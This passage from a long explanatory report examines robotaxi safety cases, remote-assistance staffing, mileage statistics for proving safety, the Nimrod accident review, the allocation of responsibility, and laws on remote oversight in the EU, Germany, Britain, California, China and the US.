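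| Two minutes in the lane is acceptable | Records of collisions with stopped cars, by type of street | Other drivers can see the car and pass it | Fog, a blind bend or an ambulance that needs the lane |

All five steps from the request to the car's departure have to work. If each works 99% of the time and their failures are unrelated, all five work only 95% of the time, so the company misses its target even though each figure in the table looks good. To reach 99% overall, each step would have to work about 99.8% of the time.

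The San Francisco blackout would have defeated the subclaim about 30-second answers. The company could exclude power cuts from its claim, but it would then have to show that the cars can leave the streets without help when the power fails.

The remote connection is easier to defend in a safety argument if the vehicle's safety doesn't depend on it. Shi and colleagues list a safe stop after a lost connection among the functions that the vehicle itself may have to provide. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) limits remote operation to places where the vehicle can reach a minimal risk condition. That rule is good only if the company also argues that the condition is safe on the road in question.

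### UL 4600 and the York methods

Koopman led the drafting of UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020 that sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product has to cover. It contains long lists of topics, such as maintenance, lost communications and misuse by passengers, and the developer has to address each one or explain why it doesn't apply. It also requires an independent assessment and measurements that show whether the safety case's claims still hold in service. These requirements make omissions harder, but the standard sets no pass mark or number of test miles, and a company can follow it and still choose too weak a safety target.

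Researchers at the University of York have published two more detailed methods. AMLAS (2021) is for a single component that has learned its task from data. Its six stages are easiest to follow for a component that detects a school bus's stop signals:

1. Define what the component does and which hazard it could contribute to, in this case passing a bus that is loading children.
2. Turn the car's safety requirement into a requirement for the component, such as missing active signals at most once in 1,000 encounters, including at dusk and in rain.
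3. Collect data that cover those conditions, and justify the choice.
4. Train the component and record why the developers chose that model.
5. Test it on data that the developers did not use in training.
6. Check it again inside the car, where a dirty lens or a late picture could spoil the result.

Each stage produces evidence and part of the argument. SACE (2022) does the same for the whole machine in its surroundings, and has a separate stage for when the machine leaves the conditions its designers planned for.

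The second stage is the hardest to do well. Aslam and colleagues point out that nobody can write a complete, pixel-level specification of what a pedestrian looks like, although the usual car safety standards rely on detailed requirements. AMLAS tells developers what order to work in, but someone still has to judge whether the chosen conditions are the ones that matter.

### Tracing a wrong answer to its cause

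A safety case can only address hazards that have been identified. One way to identify them is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), Leveson and Thomas's method, which covers people and organisations as well as machines. Neurohr and colleagues describe four steps, in which the analyst defines the losses to prevent, draws the control structure, identifies unsafe control actions and works out how each could happen.

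For a robotaxi fleet, the loss could be a child hit beside a school bus. The control structure runs from the managers, who set staffing and procedures, to the remote agent, the car's software and the brakes. Information flows back up through camera images, logs and complaints. At each level, the analyst asks what would happen if a command were missing, wrong for the situation, too early, too late, stopped too soon or kept up too long.

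One unsafe control action is for the agent to tell the car that the signals are inactive while children are boarding. This happened in Austin, and the cause is still unknown, but STPA can suggest possible causes to check. The car's prompt, "is this a school bus with active signals?", combined two questions. An agent who wasn't sure that the vehicle was a school bus could answer "No" for that reason, and the software could take this to mean that the signals were off. The picture could also have misled the agent. Land Line reported that the bus had strobing red lights, which would look dark in a still picture taken between flashes.

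If the prompt caused the wrong answer, the analyst would next look one level higher, at the people who wrote it. Perhaps nobody tested it on agents, or managers rewarded quick replies and gave agents no way to answer "I can't tell". The remedy would be to ask two separate questions, show several seconds of video, add an "I can't tell" option and keep the car stopped if the agent chooses it. Each change then becomes a claim in the safety case, supported by tests on agents. A study that only counted wrong answers would have measured an error rate and might have led to an agent being retrained, but the ambiguous prompt would have stayed in use.

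### How many miles without a death

A company could try to skip most of this argument by showing that its cars rarely kill anyone. Suppose a fleet has a true rate of *r* deaths per mile and drives *n* miles. If deaths occur independently, the chance of seeing none is

e^(−rn)

If a fleet averages *r* deaths per mile, its chance of driving *n* miles without a death falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. So if a fleet has driven *n* miles without a death, the 95% upper bound on its death rate is about 3/*n* per mile. At any higher rate, it would have had less than a 5% chance of driving that far without a death.

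*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American rate for human drivers at 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. To show a rate below 1.2, a fleet needs

3 ÷ (1.2 ÷ 100 million) = 250 million miles

without a death. Waymo drove about four million miles a week in February 2026, so this would have taken it 62 weeks, with the same software throughout. Each death makes the test longer.

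| Deaths | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.2 per 100 million | Time at four million miles a week |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 million | 62 weeks |
| 1 | 395 million | 99 weeks |
| 2 | 525 million | 131 weeks |

Even a fleet twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22% chance of driving 250 million miles without a death.

The answer also depends on the human rate chosen for comparison. The national figure includes freeways and empty country roads. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles in the areas where Waymo drove, excluding freeways. That is 2.2 vehicles per 100 million miles. A fleet could show that its rate is lower with about 136 million miles of driving.

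By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without anyone in the driver's seat. With no deaths, this would give an upper bound of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, just under the target of 1.2. But in January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. Counting that crash alone raises the bound to about 1.75. The Waymo did not cause the crash, but the figures for human drivers also include crashes they did not cause, so leaving it out would bias the comparison. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths.

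Claims about common events are much easier to support under the same rule. A company can show that its cars mishandle fewer than one school bus in 1,000 after 3,000 encounters without a mistake. Waymo told CBS News that its cars meet thousands of school buses a week, so it could gather this evidence in about a week if it has a reliable way to find its own mistakes.

### What the crash comparisons found

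Injuries are far more common than deaths, so most published comparisons use them. Waymo publishes its own comparison and updates it regularly. Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, have released a preprint. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) instead compares the types of crash, without using mileage.

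| Comparison | Driverless miles | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death, 82% fewer with any injury |
| Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 | About 50 million | 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police |
| Swiss Re with Waymo | 25.3 million | 92% fewer injury claims, 88% fewer property claims |
| Jang, 2021–2024 | Not used | Smaller shares of single-vehicle crashes and turns across another car's path |

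Robotaxi companies must report even slight contacts, while human drivers often report nothing, so a fair comparison must correct for the difference. Waymo compares its injury crashes with police records from the same counties, gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, and assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported. Teoh and colleagues instead read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They kept 159, of which 64 involved driverless Waymo cars.

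The two methods produce very different crash rates for human drivers. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. Much of the gap probably arises because Waymo corrects for unreported crashes and focuses on the busiest parts of the city, while Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area. The correct figure for Waymo's routes may lie in between. Waymo's cars have a rate of 0.67 there, about half the lower benchmark, so both benchmarks imply that they have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, but the exact percentage is uncertain.

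Empty cars also make the record look better, because nobody inside them can get hurt. About half the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied had no occupants. Jang found that 28% of serious driverless crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of serious crashes with human drivers, and that empty cars accounted for about 42% of that difference. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployments are also down by 82%. That makes it unlikely that empty cars explain most of the improvement.

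The companies write the crash descriptions themselves, which is a more awkward problem. Jang had a language model read the descriptions and compared its answers with data recorded separately. In 26 crashes, the points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model identified only seven from the text. Human readers may do better, but Teoh and colleagues also had to rely on these descriptions to decide who hit whom.

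The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a fleet could beat it and still do worse than a careful driver. Both main comparisons also leave out freeways. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) caution that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Only Waymo publishes enough mileage for such a study, so the results don't show how safe other companies' cars are.

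A low average injury rate can also hide a specific danger. Koopman's back-of-the-envelope estimate is that Waymo's cars broke school bus rules perhaps ten times as often as human drivers, though none of the violations has yet led to a collision. Waymo disputes the comparison. Both could be right, since a fleet can injure far fewer people overall than human drivers do and still be worse around school buses.

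### When the fleet changes

All these studies combine data from many versions of the software. Waymo argues that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for each, and says it evaluates every new release separately before using it. Combining versions is a reasonable way to measure the effect of the whole service so far, but it provides weaker evidence about the safety of future versions.

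Suppose the company makes a major change every eight weeks, so that each version drives about 32 million miles. Even with no deaths, the upper bound on a version's death rate would be 9.4 per 100 million miles, about eight times the human rate. The company could detect a worse version sooner by counting injury crashes. At Waymo's average rate, there would be about 21 in 32 million miles. If a new version doubled that rate, the count would rise to about 43. The company would probably notice, but only after about 20 extra crashes.

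Moving to a new city weakens the evidence in a similar way. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than human drivers', but this was based on two crashes in just over half a million miles. The true rate could have been anything from about a ninth of the human rate to nearly four times the human rate. After 21 million miles in Austin, Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Its current cities get hardly any snow, so even this much larger record is poor evidence of how safely its cars would drive in a Minneapolis winter.

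Staffing can undermine a safety case even if the cars don't change. In the earlier call-centre example, 3,000 cars kept 50 of Waymo's 70 agents busy on average. By November the company had 4,488 driverless cars. At the same rates, they would keep 75 agents busy, more than the 70 on duty in February. Waymo may well have hired more agents or reduced the number of requests, but a safety case written in February would need new evidence for its claim about waiting times.

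UL 4600 deals with such changes through safety performance indicators. Each is a measurement with a threshold, tied to one claim. Suppose the claim is that agents answer 99.8% of requests within 30 seconds. In an hour with 3,000 requests, six may wait longer. If 30 wait longer, the claim was false for that hour, even if nobody got hurt. The company should decide beforehand how to respond, such as by calling cars back until the queue is short again. Aslam and colleagues' monitors could supply another indicator, because they flag and record scenes unlike those in the training data. If the number of flagged scenes rises sharply after a move to a new city, the original tests no longer cover the cars' surroundings.

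When Waymo's cars committed school bus violations, nobody outside the company knew the threshold at which it would stop driving. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop during the hours when school buses were running, and CBS News reports that the company refused. Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to decide when to stop driving if there is proof that its cars are breaking a traffic rule. A published limit, such as two violations after a correction, would have settled the matter without a dispute.

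NHTSA's inquiry into the school bus correction covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal. But the public filing doesn't give the total number of incidents, as the blog Bot Mutiny noted in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Without that total and the number of buses the cars met before and after the correction, outsiders can't tell whether the correction lowered the incident rate.

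### Certifying remote centres at sea

Shipping has gone further than road transport towards certifying remote centres. In 2024 DNV, a private body that inspects and classifies ships, introduced a class label for autonomous and remotely operated vessels. The label states how the ship operates and where control is located for navigation, engineering, operations and safety. The aim is for such a ship to be at least as safe as a conventional one. DNV also has a standard for the skills remote operators need and a recommended scheme for certifying them.

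In 2025, the International Maritime Organization expected to finish a voluntary code for autonomous ships the following year. The code sets performance goals rather than prescribing equipment, so owners will have to argue that they meet those goals. A more specific tool, commissioned by the European Maritime Safety Agency, identifies when a centre has to intervene, what information it must receive and whether operators can respond in time given their workload.

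A certificate has to cover a ship and its control centre together, because a centre that can safely dock a small ferry may lack the pictures or controls needed for a container ship. To avoid starting from scratch for every pair, Neurohr and colleagues propose a shared database of hazards, sorted into failures of the connection, failures of the displays, failures of the operator, and dangers that arise while everything works as designed. Their example is a ship entering a difficult harbour, where the operator may adjust the automation's plan or take direct control. An analyst assessing a new ship and centre would start with the hazards recorded for similar pairs and add any new ones.

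So far this is only a concept. It could save work and pass lessons between companies, but an analyst in a hurry might copy a list of familiar hazards and miss one specific to that harbour.

### The Nimrod review

On September 2, 2006, a Nimrod patrol aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped and touched a hot air duct. The manufacturer BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005 to find this kind of danger.

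In his 2009 review of the accident, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. The people who wrote it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, so they treated the work as documenting what they already believed. BAE Systems had left more than 40% of the hazards open and had not told its customer how many were open.

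Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that someone who sets out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will tend to explain away the rest. Robotaxi companies face the same temptation. Hundreds of millions of miles of driving are much better evidence than 30 years of flying by one small fleet, but an engineer could still conclude from them that a strange log entry doesn't matter.

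Defenders of safety cases reply that an independent reviewer can correct this bias. But Haddon-Cave found that the Nimrod's independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, had failed to do its job properly. A reviewer therefore needs access to the raw data, enough time and the power to refuse approval, and preferably should not depend on the company for its next contract. Waymo says an independent audit found that its remote assistance follows industry best practice. The audit is useful evidence about procedures, but good procedures alone would not prevent a queue in a blackout.

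The other reply is to try to refute the argument as part of making it. John Goodenough and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University proposed listing the reasons why each claim might be false and then trying to eliminate them. Confidence in a claim depends on how many serious doubts remain. For the remote centre, a separate team could simulate help requests from 300 cars at six o'clock on a Friday evening, without warning the agents, or show them pictures of a bus with its lights off.

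This seems the better safeguard, because it gives somebody a reason to find the flaw. It can still fail if the team lists only doubts that are easy to dismiss, or misses the one that matters. Publishing the doubts that remain open would let outsiders judge the list and add to it. In the Nimrod's case, even the customer did not know how many hazards were still open.

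## Who answers for the fleet

In his review of the Nimrod fire, Charles Haddon-Cave criticised ten people by name. None of them had been on the aircraft, and some had made their mistakes years before the fire. When a fleet kills somebody, investigators can likewise look at the person nearest the machine or at the people who decided how the fleet would run.

### Responsibility and control

"Responsible" can mean at least three things. People are causally responsible if what they did, or failed to do, helped cause the harm. They are legally responsible if the law punishes them or makes them pay, and morally responsible if they deserve blame.

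Causation, legal penalties and blame can fall on different parties. In Austin, the remote agent answered "No" just before the car passed the school bus, so the agent probably helped cause the violation. Waymo received the traffic citations for such violations. Whether the agent deserves blame depends on what the picture showed and how the agent understood the question.

Control is the power to change what the machine does, and it can exist without responsibility, or responsibility without it. A robotaxi's software controls the brakes, but punishing the software would achieve nothing. The company's managers can't brake a car, but they choose its software, the streets it drives on and the number of agents.

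The law can make a company pay without blaming anyone. In Germany, a vehicle's keeper generally has to compensate anyone the vehicle injures, even if the keeper did nothing wrong. This is reasonable because the keeper benefits from the vehicle and can insure it, but those reasons aren't enough to justify blaming or jailing a person.

### What a supervisor could have known and changed

Under a principle that goes back to Aristotle, people deserve blame only for what they could have known and could have changed. Even a careful supervisor may be unable to know about a machine's error or to change the outcome.

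Suppose one person watches 25 trucks, looking at each for four seconds, and so returns to each truck every 100 seconds. One truck develops a fault that will kill somebody in ten seconds, and no alarm sounds. If the supervisor needs three seconds to respond, they must see the truck during the first seven. The chance of that is at most

(4 + 7) ÷ 100 = 11%

So a supervisor who does the job perfectly will miss the fault about nine times in ten. Blaming them for a miss would be unfair and would not make the next supervisor any faster.

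The principle still allows blame for earlier choices. A supervisor who chose to watch television could have known this was dangerous, even if nobody could have reacted in the last second. The manager who assigned 25 trucks to one person can also be blamed, because there were months in which to do the calculation above.

Companies are judged by what they could have known about the dangers of their systems, so they can't escape blame by not finding out. A company that never measures how long its cars wait for help is still responsible for the delays.

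### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a complex system fails, the blame tends to fall on the nearest human, who may have had little control over the system. She compares the human operator, who absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of the technology and its makers, to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

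Madeleine Clare Elish's "Moral Crumple Zones" mainly examines Air France 447 and the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. At Three Mile Island, a light showed that a valve had received the command to close, but the valve was stuck open. Early accounts stressed the operators' errors, although the display had misled them.

After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged the test car's operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. A county attorney had already found no basis for charging Uber.

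Company discipline can have the same effect on remote agents. Waymo's letter to Senator Markey describes "instant decertification for mistakes", followed by remedial training. Waymo also measures agents on how correctly and quickly they answer. Taking an agent off duty after a serious mistake is sensible, but it doesn't fix an ambiguous prompt. Aurora describes a better practice, in which investigating a human error can lead to changes in tools or procedures.

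Elish's idea explains some cases better than others. After the Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, the company lost its permits and, as Cyprus Mail notes, eventually ceased operations. Nobody was at the wheel, so the public and regulators blamed the company. Boeing also paid heavily for the 737 MAX crashes, though US prosecutors charged only one person, a former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him.

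A more basic objection is that the nearest human is sometimes at fault. The Tempe operator broke a clear rule, and calling her a crumple zone doesn't settle how much she was to blame. Elish's argument is best used as a reason to investigate the designers and managers as thoroughly as the operator before dividing the blame.

### Meaningful human control

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven ask what control people need if they are to answer for a machine's actions. Their account, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), grew out of the debate over autonomous weapons and sets two conditions:

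1. **Tracking:** the system's behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them.
2. **Tracing:** at least one person in the system's design or use understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for its effects.

In Austin, the car drove on while children were still boarding a bus, which was a good reason to stay put. This was a failure of tracking, even though a human had taken part in the decision. Tracing fails if the agent doesn't know how the car will act on an answer and the engineers don't know how agents interpret the question.

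The account doesn't require a person to watch the machine. A speed limit that somebody chose after studying stopping distances can give people more meaningful control than a supervisor who has one second to press a stop button. This fits the evidence on response times well.

The conditions are harder to apply to a large company. Passengers want to arrive quickly, residents want quiet streets and firefighters want the road clear, so engineers have to decide whose reasons the car should respond to, and the conditions don't settle that. Tracing also requires someone who understands the system well enough to answer for it. In a company with thousands of engineers, perhaps nobody does, and naming one of them anyway could create another crumple zone.

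The company could divide the task, with one person answering for the choice of streets, another for staffing and another for software releases. Somebody would then have to answer for how the parts work together, because a software release can change how many agents the company needs.

### When an oversight rule excuses a bad system

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that tell people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies ask, because they fail to spot an algorithm's mistakes and often override it when it is right.

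He also argues that an oversight rule can legitimise a flawed system, because officials can adopt the system on the grounds that a human will catch its errors. The rule falsely reassures the public and shifts responsibility from the people who chose the system to the people who operate it.

Green wrote about government decisions, such as whether to release a defendant, not about vehicles. His argument may be even stronger for fast machines, since a judge at least has time to think. Suppose a regulator refuses to approve a car that fails to detect one pedestrian in 10,000, then approves it after the company adds a remote supervisor for every ten cars. If the supervisors can't respond in time, the cars are as dangerous as before.

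His remedy is to make institutions first show why an algorithm is suitable at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would have a chance to review both. For a fleet, this would mean testing agents on realistic scenes before counting them as a safeguard.

There is still a good case for giving named people duties. If everyone in a company shares responsibility for stopping the fleet in a flood, each may wait for somebody else to act. Someone who knows the decision is theirs has a reason to prepare for it and ask for more staff. Emergency crews also need a person to call.

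A person's duties must match their power and the time they have to act. It is fair to hold a named person responsible for picking up a phone within 30 seconds or withdrawing cars from a flooded district, but not for preventing a collision one second away.

### What the laws demand

The table compares eight sets of rules. Some name a person, others a company, and few set a time limit.

| Rules | Who has the duty | What they must be able to do | Time allowed | After a breach |
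|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The provider, and the user organisation that assigns the overseers | Disregard, override or stop the system | None stated | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving | A technical supervisor, whom the keeper must provide | Approve manoeuvres and deactivate the vehicle | Without culpable delay | Damages, and possible loss of the operating permit |
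| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The authorised company and, with nobody in charge on board, a licensed operator | Keep the vehicle safe, detect problems and respond | Left to detailed rules | Fines, suspension, or prosecution for false safety information |
| California since July 2026 | The manufacturer | Talk to emergency crews and clear cars from an area | 30 seconds for calls, two minutes for clearance orders | Notice of noncompliance, possible action on the permit |
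| California from July 2028 | The manufacturer, through local technicians | Also move or tow a car on site | Immediate dispatch, with arrival times to follow | Up to $10,000 per vehicle |
| China's 2023 guidelines for driverless taxis | A remote safety operator | Supervise no more than three cars | None stated | Possible loss of the city's consent |
| US rules for small drones | The remote pilot in command | Direct one aircraft at a time | None stated | Fines or loss of the pilot's certificate |
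| International code for autonomous ships | The master, on board or ashore | Intervene when necessary | Depends on the ship | No penalty of its own, because the code is voluntary |

Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet, because the EU postponed its high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for systems in listed uses such as critical infrastructure, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The postponement took effect in July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

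Even then, Article 14 will not apply directly to cars, aircraft, trains or ships. These remain mainly under their own safety laws, which the European Commission has to adapt to the Act's requirements over time. Under the article, providers must help overseers "remain aware" of automation bias, which is a weak remedy, since knowing about over-reliance does not prevent it. The requirement that a stop command halt the system in a safe state is more useful, because designers must work out what that state is.

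Germany comes closest to naming a person who answers for a robotaxi. This person, the technical supervisor, approves manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes, deactivates it when its signals show that this is necessary, and contacts the passengers after a safety stop. Shi and colleagues cite researchers who call such powers "remote intervention", because the supervisor can release or stop a vehicle without steering it. The vehicle must be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself, so the law does not depend on the supervisor's reflexes.

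German law requires the supervisor to act without culpable delay but sets no fixed time limit. That fits the principle about what a person could have known and changed, but it leaves the courts to decide what delay is culpable when 20 cars stop at once. The law doesn't fix the number of vehicles per supervisor, but it does require technical qualifications, which would exclude many people who could respond well to a car's requests for help.

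Britain puts most of the duty on companies. An authorised company must keep its vehicles up to the standard of "careful and competent human drivers". If a vehicle can hand control to a person on board, that person is generally immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drives itself. Companies must also name an individual who answers for the safety information they give the government, and who can face prosecution if it is false or incomplete. Naming an individual makes sense here because that person has time to check the documents. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, with permits for pilot services before then.

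The International Maritime Organization planned to adopt a voluntary code for autonomous ships in May 2026 and a binding one by 2030, to take effect in 2032. Its working groups agreed that every autonomous ship should have a human master, even if nobody is on board, and that the master must have the means to intervene. Sailors and courts already know what a master is responsible for, but a master ashore cannot smell smoke or feel the engine vibrate.

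### California's duties to emergency crews

California sets the clearest time limits. Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) reports that since July 1, 2026, the state has required a remote human to answer the emergency line within 30 seconds and cars to have a two-way voice link. Within two minutes of an official message, the company must also direct its fleet to leave or avoid an area. The long waits on Waymo's hotline during the blackout would break the 30-second rule.

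When a driverless car breaks a traffic law, police can also issue its manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance," according to the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026), an analysis of the bill that extends these duties. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 30, and most of it takes effect in July 2028.

The new law requires companies to send a technician immediately when a car blocks traffic or an emergency official asks for help. After a fleetwide failure, the company must also tell cities where its cars are and what condition they are in. CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), which reproduces the official digest, lists three powers that remote staff must have over commercial vehicles without manual controls: putting the vehicle in neutral, making it move as an emergency official directs, and shutting it down and keeping it in place.

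The new law may require Zoox to add a way to order its robotaxi, which has no steering wheel, to move. According to Zoox's letter, the vehicle now decides whether and how to follow a remote suggestion. Under the law, it could not treat a firefighter's direction to move as only a suggestion, though it might still need to refuse if somebody is under it.

The penalties look too small to justify the cost of better preparation. A city can seek up to $10,000 for each vehicle that blocks emergency crews for more than 30 minutes. If all 60 or so cars that people had to retrieve in the blackout had done this, the maximum penalty would have been about $600,000. Keeping the 127 extra agents from the earlier blackout example on duty all year would cost about $22 million at $20 an hour. Waymo could find a cheaper reserve, and it also has an incentive to keep its permit, because losing it would cost far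 more than the penalty. The 30-minute threshold is also far too long for someone in cardiac arrest.

### The staffing ratio that California dropped

The sponsor, State Senator Dave Cortese, originally wanted a limit on the number of cars per remote worker. In *No Driver, No Oversight?*, his office promised to end "one person monitoring dozens of vehicles with no accountability". An early analysis for the California Legislature described a minimum of one remote worker for every three passenger vehicles, and a later one described a minimum of one for every five. The official digest of the final law contains no ratio.

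A ratio of one person to three cars would have required about 1,000 people on duty for Waymo's fleet in February, instead of 70. The Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, objected in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* that the ratio treated remote drivers and assistants alike and ignored how often cars request help.

The objection is sound. Cortese's slogan also misdescribes Waymo's agents, who don't monitor cars. But regulators can't base a rule on how often cars ask for help while the companies keep those figures secret. A limit on how long cars wait for help would work better than a staffing ratio, because it would require more staff when requests increase and allow fewer when the cars improve.

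In December 2023, China's transport ministry issued guidelines that let fully driverless taxis operate without a safety operator on board if the city agrees and there is at least one remote operator for every three cars. According to an investment newsletter reposted by Human Progress, regulators have since loosened this limit, and the robotaxi company Pony.ai reported one operator for 20 cars in early 2025 and was aiming for one for 30. This is weak evidence for the current rule, but it suggests that the original limit did not last long.

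The American limit for small drones is stricter, at one aircraft per pilot, though the Federal Aviation Administration can waive it. In August 2025 the agency proposed separate rules for longer flights that would let one person oversee several highly automated drones. A higher limit makes sense only if software keeps the drones away from people.

### The American dispute over remote staff

No binding federal rule sets standards for the people who assist robotaxis. Senator Markey's office (2026) announced in March that he was preparing a bill on where these people work, how quickly signals reach them, what qualifications they need and what companies must report. Markey (2026) also wrote to NHTSA that remote operators are an important backup but can introduce new risks without proper oversight.

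The companies reply that the vehicle stays in control and can reject bad advice, so where remote staff work matters less than it would for remote driving. Aurora follows a voluntary 2023 industry standard, and Waymo hired the certification company TÜV SÜD to check its remote assistance against it. May Mobility told Markey that request rates are not comparable between companies and could mislead the public. Nuro's letter supports "risk-based regulation", so not every company opposes federal rules.

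The dispute about location mainly concerns Waymo, which has about half of its agents in the Philippines. They must hold a Philippine driving licence, and Waymo trains them in local American road rules. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that a foreign licence is no substitute for an American one. Unfamiliar traffic signs are a reasonable concern, but the agent who gave the wrong answer in Austin was in Michigan, so a rule on location would not have prevented that mistake. Testing agents on school bus signals would be more useful than such a rule.

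In Colorado Politics' *What happens when robotaxis meet motorcades in DC?* (2026), Missy Cummings makes a separate security argument, warning about remote operators watching live footage of Washington. Waymo answers that its cars can refuse unsafe guidance. This is a good answer to the fear that somebody abroad could hijack a car, but it doesn't address what that person could learn from the footage. The Trucker's *Bot Auto to use U.S.-based remote assistants for its autonomous trucking operations* reports that the company has promised to use only staff in the United States, so that police and firefighters can communicate with them reliably.

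California's new law requires remote drivers to be in the United States and to hold a licence valid in the state. An early version also covered remote assistants. Based on the official digest, Waymo's remote assistants abroad can probably keep working, because they advise the cars and do not drive them.

A House bill on driverless trucks raises the same question of definition. FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework* explains that remote staff who perform the driving task would need commercial licences and have to work in the United States. Their time spent monitoring would count as driving time. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, while federal rules generally limit truck drivers to 11 hours of driving. If the bill covered these specialists, they would need at least an hour away from monitoring in each shift. If it treated them as advisers, the limit might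 not apply, although they would be just as tired. The bill also leaves the courts to decide who is liable for a crash.

Many companies want national rules to replace differing state ones. Fox News' *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states* reports that a House committee advanced the SELF DRIVE Act by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026, with support from Tesla and Honda. National vehicle standards would spare companies from designing a different car for each state. But if the law also overrode California's emergency duties before NHTSA had written its own, fire crews could lose the 30-second answer that California requires.

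NHTSA has started to look at remote assistance. On July 8, it warned developers of "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency crews. Later that month, it opened a public consultation on guidance that covers remote assistance, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). The guidance would not bind the companies. A bill by Representative Kevin Mullin would require NHTSA, within two years, to set minimum standards for helping emergency crews, but Legal 500 wrote in early November that this Congress was unlikely to act on it.

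NHTSA already requires companies to report crashes. It could also require them to report how often their cars signal for help and how long responses take, including on the worst days.
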